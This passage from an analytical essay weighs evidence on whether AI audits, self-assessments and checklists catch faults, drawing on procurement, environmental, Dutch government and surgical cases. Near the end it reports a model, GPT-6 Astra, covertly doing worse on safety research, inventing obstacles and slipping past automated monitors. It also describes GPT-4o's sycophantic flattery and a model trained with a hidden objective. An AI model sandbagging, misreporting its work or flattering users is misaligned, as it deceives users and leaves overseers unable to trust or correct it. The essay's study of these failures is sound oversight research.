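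Those assessments have not begun. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the planned requirement for third-party certification and kept self-assessment (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Officials feared that the cost would drive small firms out of defence work when the military needed them (SC Media, 2026, *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements*). An assessment firm in Florida has sued, arguing that the Pentagon bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*). The firm has a commercial interest, and the cost to small contractors is a serious concern. But the suspension leaves the department relying heavily on scores that it rates as low confidence under its own method.

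### Blank answers and vague ones

AI vendors more often leave out a score than give a false one, which someone could at least disprove. Many vendors that sell to American state and local governments fill in a FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions designed by a coalition of public bodies. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and officials.

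Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got full marks. But 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data with "proprietary methods". Another claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a city could not interpret without knowing what questions the vendor had used and how it had judged the answers.

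The interviews help explain these gaps. The coalition publishes FactSheets in a searchable register, and vendors saw them as a chance to advertise. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also worried about legal risk and competitors. The coalition's reviewers mainly checked that the form was complete, so a vendor that filled every box with favourable text had little reason to add a test result that might put off a buyer.

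Publishing the answers may therefore make them less informative. One official described a vendor that had answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency and knew that the form "wasn't a 'gotcha'". Vendors might reveal more in response to private follow-up questions than on a public form, but applicants, journalists and other cities would not see those answers. An agency could reasonably use both the public form and private questions, and refuse to buy from a vendor that will not give it test results even in confidence.

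Studies of AI developers have found similar gaps. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. About 74 per cent of the cards had a section on training, but only 17 per cent had one on limitations and 15 per cent had one on evaluation. Many of those models came from hobbyists and small teams, who may have had no tests to report.

The largest developers have less excuse for incomplete answers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, but the researchers had made the questions more demanding, so the fall does not prove that companies had become more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Since IBM could answer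 nearly all the questions, the others can't easily claim that commercial secrecy prevents them from doing the same.

Language models have also made it much easier to write a file that looks complete. A vendor can use one to draft a polished bias policy and risk assessment within minutes. A careful file used to be weak evidence that somebody had spent time thinking about the subject, and now it is hardly evidence of that. Reviewers can respond by asking for material that a vendor could supply only by doing the work or by lying, such as dated test logs or the individual decisions behind an impact ratio. It is also much easier to punish a vendor for forging a log than for writing a vague paragraph.

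### A trial that made auditors more honest

The best evidence that dishonest reporting can be reduced comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires plants with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reported bad news could lose a client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a different system over two years, choosing at random which of 473 plants would switch to it. They published the results in 2013.

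| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Who rechecked the readings | Nobody, as a rule | Independent technicians, for a random sample |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors, in the second year |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles, a common air pollutant. Technicians who took their own measurements found that 59 per cent did. The auditors therefore caught at most about 12 per cent of the plants over the limit. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by carelessness alone.

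Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The new system also led the plants to reduce their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

The trial is strong evidence that third-party auditors can become more honest when the company they audit no longer controls their income and someone may recheck their work. It can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. For example, paying auditors from a central fund might have achieved little if nobody had rechecked their readings.

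Two features of the trial would be hard to copy for AI. The first is that measurements could be repeated. A technician can return to a chimney and measure it again, but nobody can recheck a vendor's statement that its data are "diverse" until the vendor defines the word. The method would work much better for an impact ratio, which a second auditor could recalculate from the original decisions. The second is that the regulator in Gujarat knew which plants needed an audit. In New York, better pay for auditors would not affect an employer that never hires one.

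AI companies mostly still work under something like Gujarat's usual system. The developers that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors themselves. Brundage and colleagues would have someone other than the developer pay the auditors only at AAL-3 and above, but the Gujarat results suggest doing this at the lower levels too.

### How to measure honesty in AI audits

New York could run a similar trial. The city would assign auditors at random to half the employers that publish bias audits, pay those auditors from a common fund, and let the other employers keep choosing their own. A second team would recalculate the ratios in both groups from the employers' original records. If 40 per cent of ordinary audits contained a serious error and the new system halved that, about 80 audits in each group would give the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.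 Gerchick and colleagues found only 44 audit reports in the law's first 16 months, so the city might need several years or help from other states.

The trial would miss employers that exempt themselves, so the city would need to study them separately. Inspectors could take a random sample of 100 employers that say the law does not apply to them and watch how their recruiters use the software. If 30 needed an audit, the city could estimate with 95 per cent confidence that between 21 and 39 per cent of such employers had wrongly exempted themselves. The city would then have an estimate instead of guesswork about null compliance, and it would not need access to any vendor's model.

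The Defense Department could publish useful evidence much sooner. Its database holds contractors' self-scores and, for some contractors, scores given by its own staff. It could release these pairs without names so that readers could see the typical gap. The contractors with two scores are not a random sample, since the department's *NIST Requirement Notice* lets officials consider risk and a programme's importance when deciding how often to assess a company. Even so, a few hundred pairs would give a much better idea than one lawsuit of whether MORSECORP was unusual.

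## Do checklists and self-assessments catch failures before harm?

A truthful self-assessment does no good if nobody notices the fault it records, or if somebody does but the organisation launches the system anyway. It therefore matters whether a study measured checklist completion, faults found, or a reduction in harm.

Suppose 100 employers are about to start using faulty screening tools. Ninety complete a checklist, 36 of those notice the fault, and 18 of those fix it before launch. The employers can truthfully report a 90 per cent completion rate, which is the easiest figure to collect, but applicants are better off at only 18 of the 100. Data on harm to applicants is the hardest to collect.

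### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) checks how the Dutch government spends public money. Its *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) is one of the most thorough process reviews of working algorithms. The framework has eight questions on governance, 24 on the model and its data, 15 on privacy, and a set on IT management. For example, auditors ask whether anyone monitors the model's output and whether staff lose their access when they change jobs.

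Each agency had to explain how it limited every risk and supply documents to support its answer. At least two auditors then rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, based on the documents, conversations with staff and their observations during them. The agency could respond and send more evidence before the rating became final. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important point.

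| What the algorithm does | Result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed | – |
| Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed | – |
| Sends municipalities signals about welfare payments to check | Passed | – |
| Helps award housing benefit | Failed | Weak control over who could access or change it |
| Helps assess state pension claims | Failed | Weak control over who could access or change it |
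| Scores applications for Covid-19 business support | Failed | Weak control over who could access or change it |
| Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed | The agency could not check its supplier's algorithm |
| Searches for migrants who are already registered | Failed | Poor agreements with the supplier |
| Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed | No check for bias |

The review found faults, mostly in how the agencies controlled their algorithms. The passport office, for example, had outsourced its photo checker under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm, and it did not know which features the software used. It therefore could not tell whether the software rejected people of some nationalities more often. An auditor could discover these faults from the contract and a conversation, but would have to run photos through the software to find out whether it was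 biased.

The auditors saw most of the models and could broadly explain how they worked. But on bias, they mainly asked whether each agency had checked for it. The documents showed that most had not, just as documents had shown that the South Wales Police had not. The Court therefore wrote that it could not rule out that some of the algorithms were biased.

Some of the faults may have been in the paperwork. In *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022), the justice minister told parliament that the Court had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as fully effective, and that the police had most of the others in place but had not recorded them well enough. The Court also marked the police down for having no privacy assessment. In later answers to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2022), the government argued that the law on police data did not require one and that the Court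 had applied the wrong law.

The minister was defending a police force she supervised, and an auditor can't rely on a check that nobody wrote down. Still, if she was right, a system could fail this review even though it behaves well. She also conceded that leaving nationality out of the model did not rule out indirect discrimination, and she asked the police to check again for bias.

### What happened after the Dutch audit

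After talking to the auditors, the police decided to block some data they did not need on arrival, instead of collecting it and removing it later. They also began working with a university on ways to detect bias.

The six algorithms that failed the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) all stayed in use. The state secretary for digitisation asked the departments' own information and privacy officers whether this was responsible, and they answered that the risks were sufficiently under control for the time being. In this self-assessment, the departments decided that problems found by an outside audit could wait. The Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

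The Court chose algorithms that it thought likely to have problems, so the six failures out of nine are weak evidence about government algorithms in general. It also left out systems that agencies had already switched off. One of these selected benefit applications for manual checks, and the Dutch privacy regulator had found its use of nationality discriminatory. It would have been a good test of the framework because it was already known to be faulty. The framework would probably have caught the problem, since a list of the model's inputs would have included nationality, but that is easy to say in hindsight.

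Very few Dutch systems get this much attention. By October 2024 the Court had counted 433 AI systems the government was using or had tested, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Nobody had properly assessed the dangers of about half of them. A letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), says the Court examines three algorithms a year. At that rate, examining the 120 AI systems in regular use in 2024 would take 40 years.

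Finding a possible fault does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. In 2020, researchers warned the Dutch justice ministry that Oxrec, an algorithm used in the probation service, could lead to ethnic profiling because it used postcodes. An official told reporters years later that the ministry took the warning "very seriously" but thought there was enough scientific evidence to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the official could not rule out that the system had led to people being released too early or held too long, though she thought it very unlikely.

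### A prototype tried on two systems

The Dutch auditors judged mainly how agencies managed their algorithms. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review that also grades the results. An outside assessor interviews everyone from the leaders who ordered a system to the people it affects, and collects its data, code, models and documents. The assessor then uses a "maturity matrix", a table of good practices from the first idea to monitoring after launch, and grades the process and outcome of each practice separately on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

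Grading process and outcome separately is useful. A team might earn a high process grade because every department approves how the tool will fit into its work, but the outcome grade will be low if the tool turns out to be worse than the old way of working.

The researchers tried the method on two systems. One tagged business documents at a large company, which had already shut it down. The other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and the agency was still testing it. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each.

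These interviews turned up problems that a tester who could only query the models would have missed. One person said that managers had wanted the document tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it would work. Another described it as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who was supposed to use the model wanted to know how it affected people seeking housing, but had no way to find out.

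But the researchers collected no data on how either system performed, so they tried only the process half of their method. Their scale for the final report includes a grade for reviews in which the assessor had inadequate access, and both pilots might have deserved it. They had also used the first system to develop the matrix, so it is less surprising that they found problems there when they applied it. The reasons for a project's failure are also much easier to see in hindsight.

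After a ten-minute presentation, six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance mostly thought the method sound and usable. One could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party review. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study that followed systems over time. They report that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI come with no evidence that they are usable or effective, so even two small pilots provide more evidence than most checklist designers can offer.

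### Surgical checklists and deaths

Neither the Dutch audit nor the prototype measured harm. The best evidence that a checklist can reduce harm comes from surgery, where hospitals routinely count deaths and complications.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm who the patient is and where they will operate, check that the patient has had any antibiotics needed, and count the sponges. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients treated before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. Deaths and complications fell substantially, and many health systems adopted it.

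Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist in 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
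| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Support for staff | Local study teams introduced the checklist and trained staff | Left largely to each hospital |

Chance does not explain the difference between Ontario and the eight hospitals. In Ontario, the odds of death with the checklist were 0.91 times the odds without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The checklist may have cut deaths there by as much as a fifth, but the data rule out anything close to the halving in the eight hospitals.

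One explanation is that many surgical teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The hospitals reported compliance well above 90 per cent. The patient-safety expert Lucian Leape argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the study, that the checklist had probably failed because staff had not really used it. Leape had no observations from Ontario's operating rooms to prove this, but researchers have seen it happen elsewhere. Levy, Senter and colleagues watched 142 operations for *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), at a children's hospital that had recorded 100 per cent compliance for the checks before the first cut. The teams completed an average of four of the 13 checks, and none completed them all.

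Another explanation is that the first study overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes or from the researchers' attention. Several of the hospitals were also in poorer countries and had more room to improve. In the four hospitals in richer countries, complications clearly fell, but the fall in the death rate from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent could have been chance.

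Later studies suggest that both explanations are partly right. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in random order across surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. In South Carolina, deaths fell in 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary programme to introduce the checklist with training and support, and did not fall in the others. Hospitals that volunteer for and finish such a programme may be better run to begin with, so the Norwegian trial is the stronger evidence. It seems that a surgical checklist can prevent harm if people use it properly, but that requiring hospitals to report its use does little to ensure that they do.

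An AI regulator that counts completed impact assessments is in much the same position as Ontario's health ministry. The regulator would learn more by watching a few teams go through their checklists, as Levy and colleagues did.

The size of the benefit from surgical checklists does not carry over to AI checklists. Surgeons already knew that infections and forgotten sponges harm patients, and how to prevent them. The checklist reminds them of a proven step minutes before it matters. With many AI checklists, a team instead has to imagine what could go wrong months later, and has no proven remedy for the problems it thinks of. Hospitals also learn within 30 days whether a patient has died or had complications, while an employer may never learn that its screening tool turned away good applicants.

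The closest match in AI to a surgical checklist is probably a short list of known steps just before launch. Staff would check that this is the version the team tested and that the safety filters are switched on for every customer. They would also identify who can stop the launch and check whether anyone has asked them. The evidence from surgery gives some reason to expect that such a list would help, but much less reason to expect that a long ethics questionnaire would.

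### The GPT-4o update that testers disliked

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, the crucial question was whether anyone could stop the launch. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

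*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's review of a model update before launch. The update did well on automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

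The review was complete and came close to finding the fault, but it failed because a tester's unease could not override a good score. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when the numbers look good. Practitioners in Madaio and colleagues' workshops had asked for this kind of standing to object.

A careful process reviewer could also have anticipated the problem. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and the company had discussed the risk internally, but it had no test for sycophancy before launch. A reviewer who compared the rules with the tests would have learned that OpenAI had no reliable way to detect sycophancy, though not that this particular update was sycophantic.

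### Anthropic's account of its own speed

The GPT-4o review concerned one update, whereas Anthropic's risk reports are self-assessments of the whole company. The second report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers four kinds of threat, including the possibility that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative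 than "less than two".

The public sentence was true if Anthropic's central estimate was right. But that estimate was uncertain and very close to a round number, and the sentence presented it as a reassuring statement about which side of that number the company was on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

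METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's review showed that the public version sounded more certain than the private one, but it did not prove the company wrong, because Anthropic's figure is well within that range. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

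METR spotted the difference in wording by comparing two documents, without running a model. Process review succeeded here, but it depended on access to the private version, because a reader of the public report could not have found the discrepancy. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* said that the argument in Anthropic's February report left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The August report at least discussed such a speed-up, so outside criticism may have improved the self-assessment.

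Reviewers' access varied even within the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined a different section for METR using only the internal version of the report. They call their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge the reasoning but had little way to discover anything Anthropic had left out of both versions.

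According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests. The gap affected the company's safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed it earlier, and retroactively changed its rating of that risk. The company deserves credit for finding and publishing the gap, but a short checklist of known steps ought to catch this kind of fault sooner.

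### The model that did worse on safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, describing a failure it had found in its own model, GPT-6 Astra. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with some safety research, and the model did not tell them that it was doing worse work.

To measure the problem, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research and about 10 per cent when it was described as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. The newer model's lower completion rate on safety research was associated with its ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models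 to evade monitoring. OpenAI says that for many of these tasks an open refusal would arguably have been right.

This is a clear success for self-assessment. The staff used the model every day, noticed that something was wrong, and could then design an experiment to confirm it. An outsider with a checklist would have had little chance of finding the problem. Before the staff noticed it, OpenAI could have truthfully answered that it knew of no such behaviour.

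OpenAI's routine checks also failed in the Astra case, because its automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour. When OpenAI published its findings, people outside the company were already using Astra, and OpenAI had not found the exact cause. In 2025, METR had used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. That conclusion may well have been right for GPT-5, but the Astra case is a reason to be careful about relying on similar reviews of newer models.

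### Why published failures are a poor sample

We can learn very little about how often developers' reviews succeed by counting these cases, because the public hears about only some of the faults that reviewers catch and only some of those they miss.

Suppose a company's models have 100 serious faults in a year, and its reviews catch 80 of them before launch. The company fixes all 80 but publishes an account of only four. Users and journalists discover 16 of the 20 it missed. The public now knows of 20 faults, 16 of which the company missed, and would conclude that its reviews miss 80 per cent of serious faults, when they actually miss 20 per cent.

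The bias can also go the other way. A company might publish every fault it caught before launch but none it found afterward, which would make its reviews look excellent. Some faults are never noticed, so they are missing from every count.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz took the voluntary disclosures in Anthropic's August report as a moderately good sign, assuming Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst faults. That is a sensible reading, but readers cannot check the assumption. Punishing a company for each fault it admits would only make such reports rarer.

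It would help if developers published how many launches they reviewed, how many they delayed or cancelled because of a concern, and how many faults they discovered only afterwards. They could do this without describing any of them in detail. Pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses to NASA in confidence since 1976. A similar system for AI would collect many faults that now stay in companies' internal records, though nobody would know how many still went unreported.

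### Planting faults on purpose

None of these studies compared a self-assessment with a model test on the same AI systems. Researchers can calculate a detection rate only if they know how many faults were present, and the simplest way to know is to plant them.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. A process reviewer can also ask for training data, so the result doesn't simply favour testing models over reviewing documents. The experiment covered only one model, and no team worked from a checklist.

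A larger trial could add one. To give the faults a chance of leaving traces in the developers' records, the organisers could plant them before development starts. They might give 120 teams a brief and a set of data, and ask each to build a small screening tool and document its work as usual. Forty teams would get sound materials. The other 80 would get one fault each, with 20 teams for each of these:

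- Some women in the training data who did the job well have the label "unsuitable".
- One column in the data contains a code that employers add only after hiring someone, so the tool looks excellent in tests and fails on new applicants.
- A software update after the final test changes the scores, so the documents describe an earlier version.
- The brief gives nobody the authority to switch the tool off.

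A tester who can query the tool has a good chance of finding the first fault but cannot find the last. Someone who reads the documents carefully might find either. The mix of faults matters because organisers could decide the result in advance by planting only one kind.

Each team would then assess its own tool with a checklist. An outside reviewer would examine the documents and interview the team, and another outsider would only query the tool. None of them would see the others' findings. The results for the self-assessments and the tests might look like this:

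| | Test finds the fault | Test misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment finds the fault | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Self-assessment misses it | 32 | 20 | 52 |
| Total | 48 | 32 | 80 |

The detection rates here are 35 per cent for self-assessment and 60 per cent for testing. Since both methods were applied to the same tools, the comparison depends on the faults that only one method found, which were 32 for testing and 12 for self-assessment. McNemar's test, the standard method for such paired results, gives z = (32 − 12) / √(32 + 12) ≈ 3.0, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

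The 12 faults that only the self-assessments found may be the most useful result. They raise the total found from 48 to 60, which would justify keeping the checklist even though it did worse than testing. If the self-assessments had found almost no faults that testing missed, the checklist would add almost nothing. Results on the 40 sound tools would show how often each method raises a false alarm.

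So far the trial measures only whether reviewers find faults. To measure harm, the organisers could tell a random half of the teams that any fault in their self-assessment blocks the launch until an outsider approves the repair, and let the other half launch as they saw fit. The organisers would then run every launched tool on the same new applicants, whose suitability they already knew, and count how many suitable applicants each tool rejected. If 30 of 40 faulty tools still had their fault at launch under the looser rule and 18 of 40 did under the stricter one, z would be about 2.7. That would be good evidence that the power to stop a launch matters, as it seemed to with GPT-4o.

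The teams would know they were in a trial and would probably fill in their checklists more carefully than usual. A company could avoid this by planting faults in its ordinary work and telling staff that it does so, but not when. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. The company would have to remove every planted fault before launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" to set standards and hold audit firms accountable, and this body could test those firms in the same way.

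Planted faults can also help estimate the number of real ones. The computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed this method for ordinary software in the early 1970s. If reviewers find s of S planted faults and n real ones, the total number of real faults is roughly n × S / s. Suppose a company plants 20 faults, and its reviewers find eight of them along with six real ones. The estimate is 6 × 20 / 8 = 15 real faults, so about nine would still be undiscovered. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Real ones are probably harder to find, because people can plant only the kinds of faults they have thought of, so nine is likely too low.
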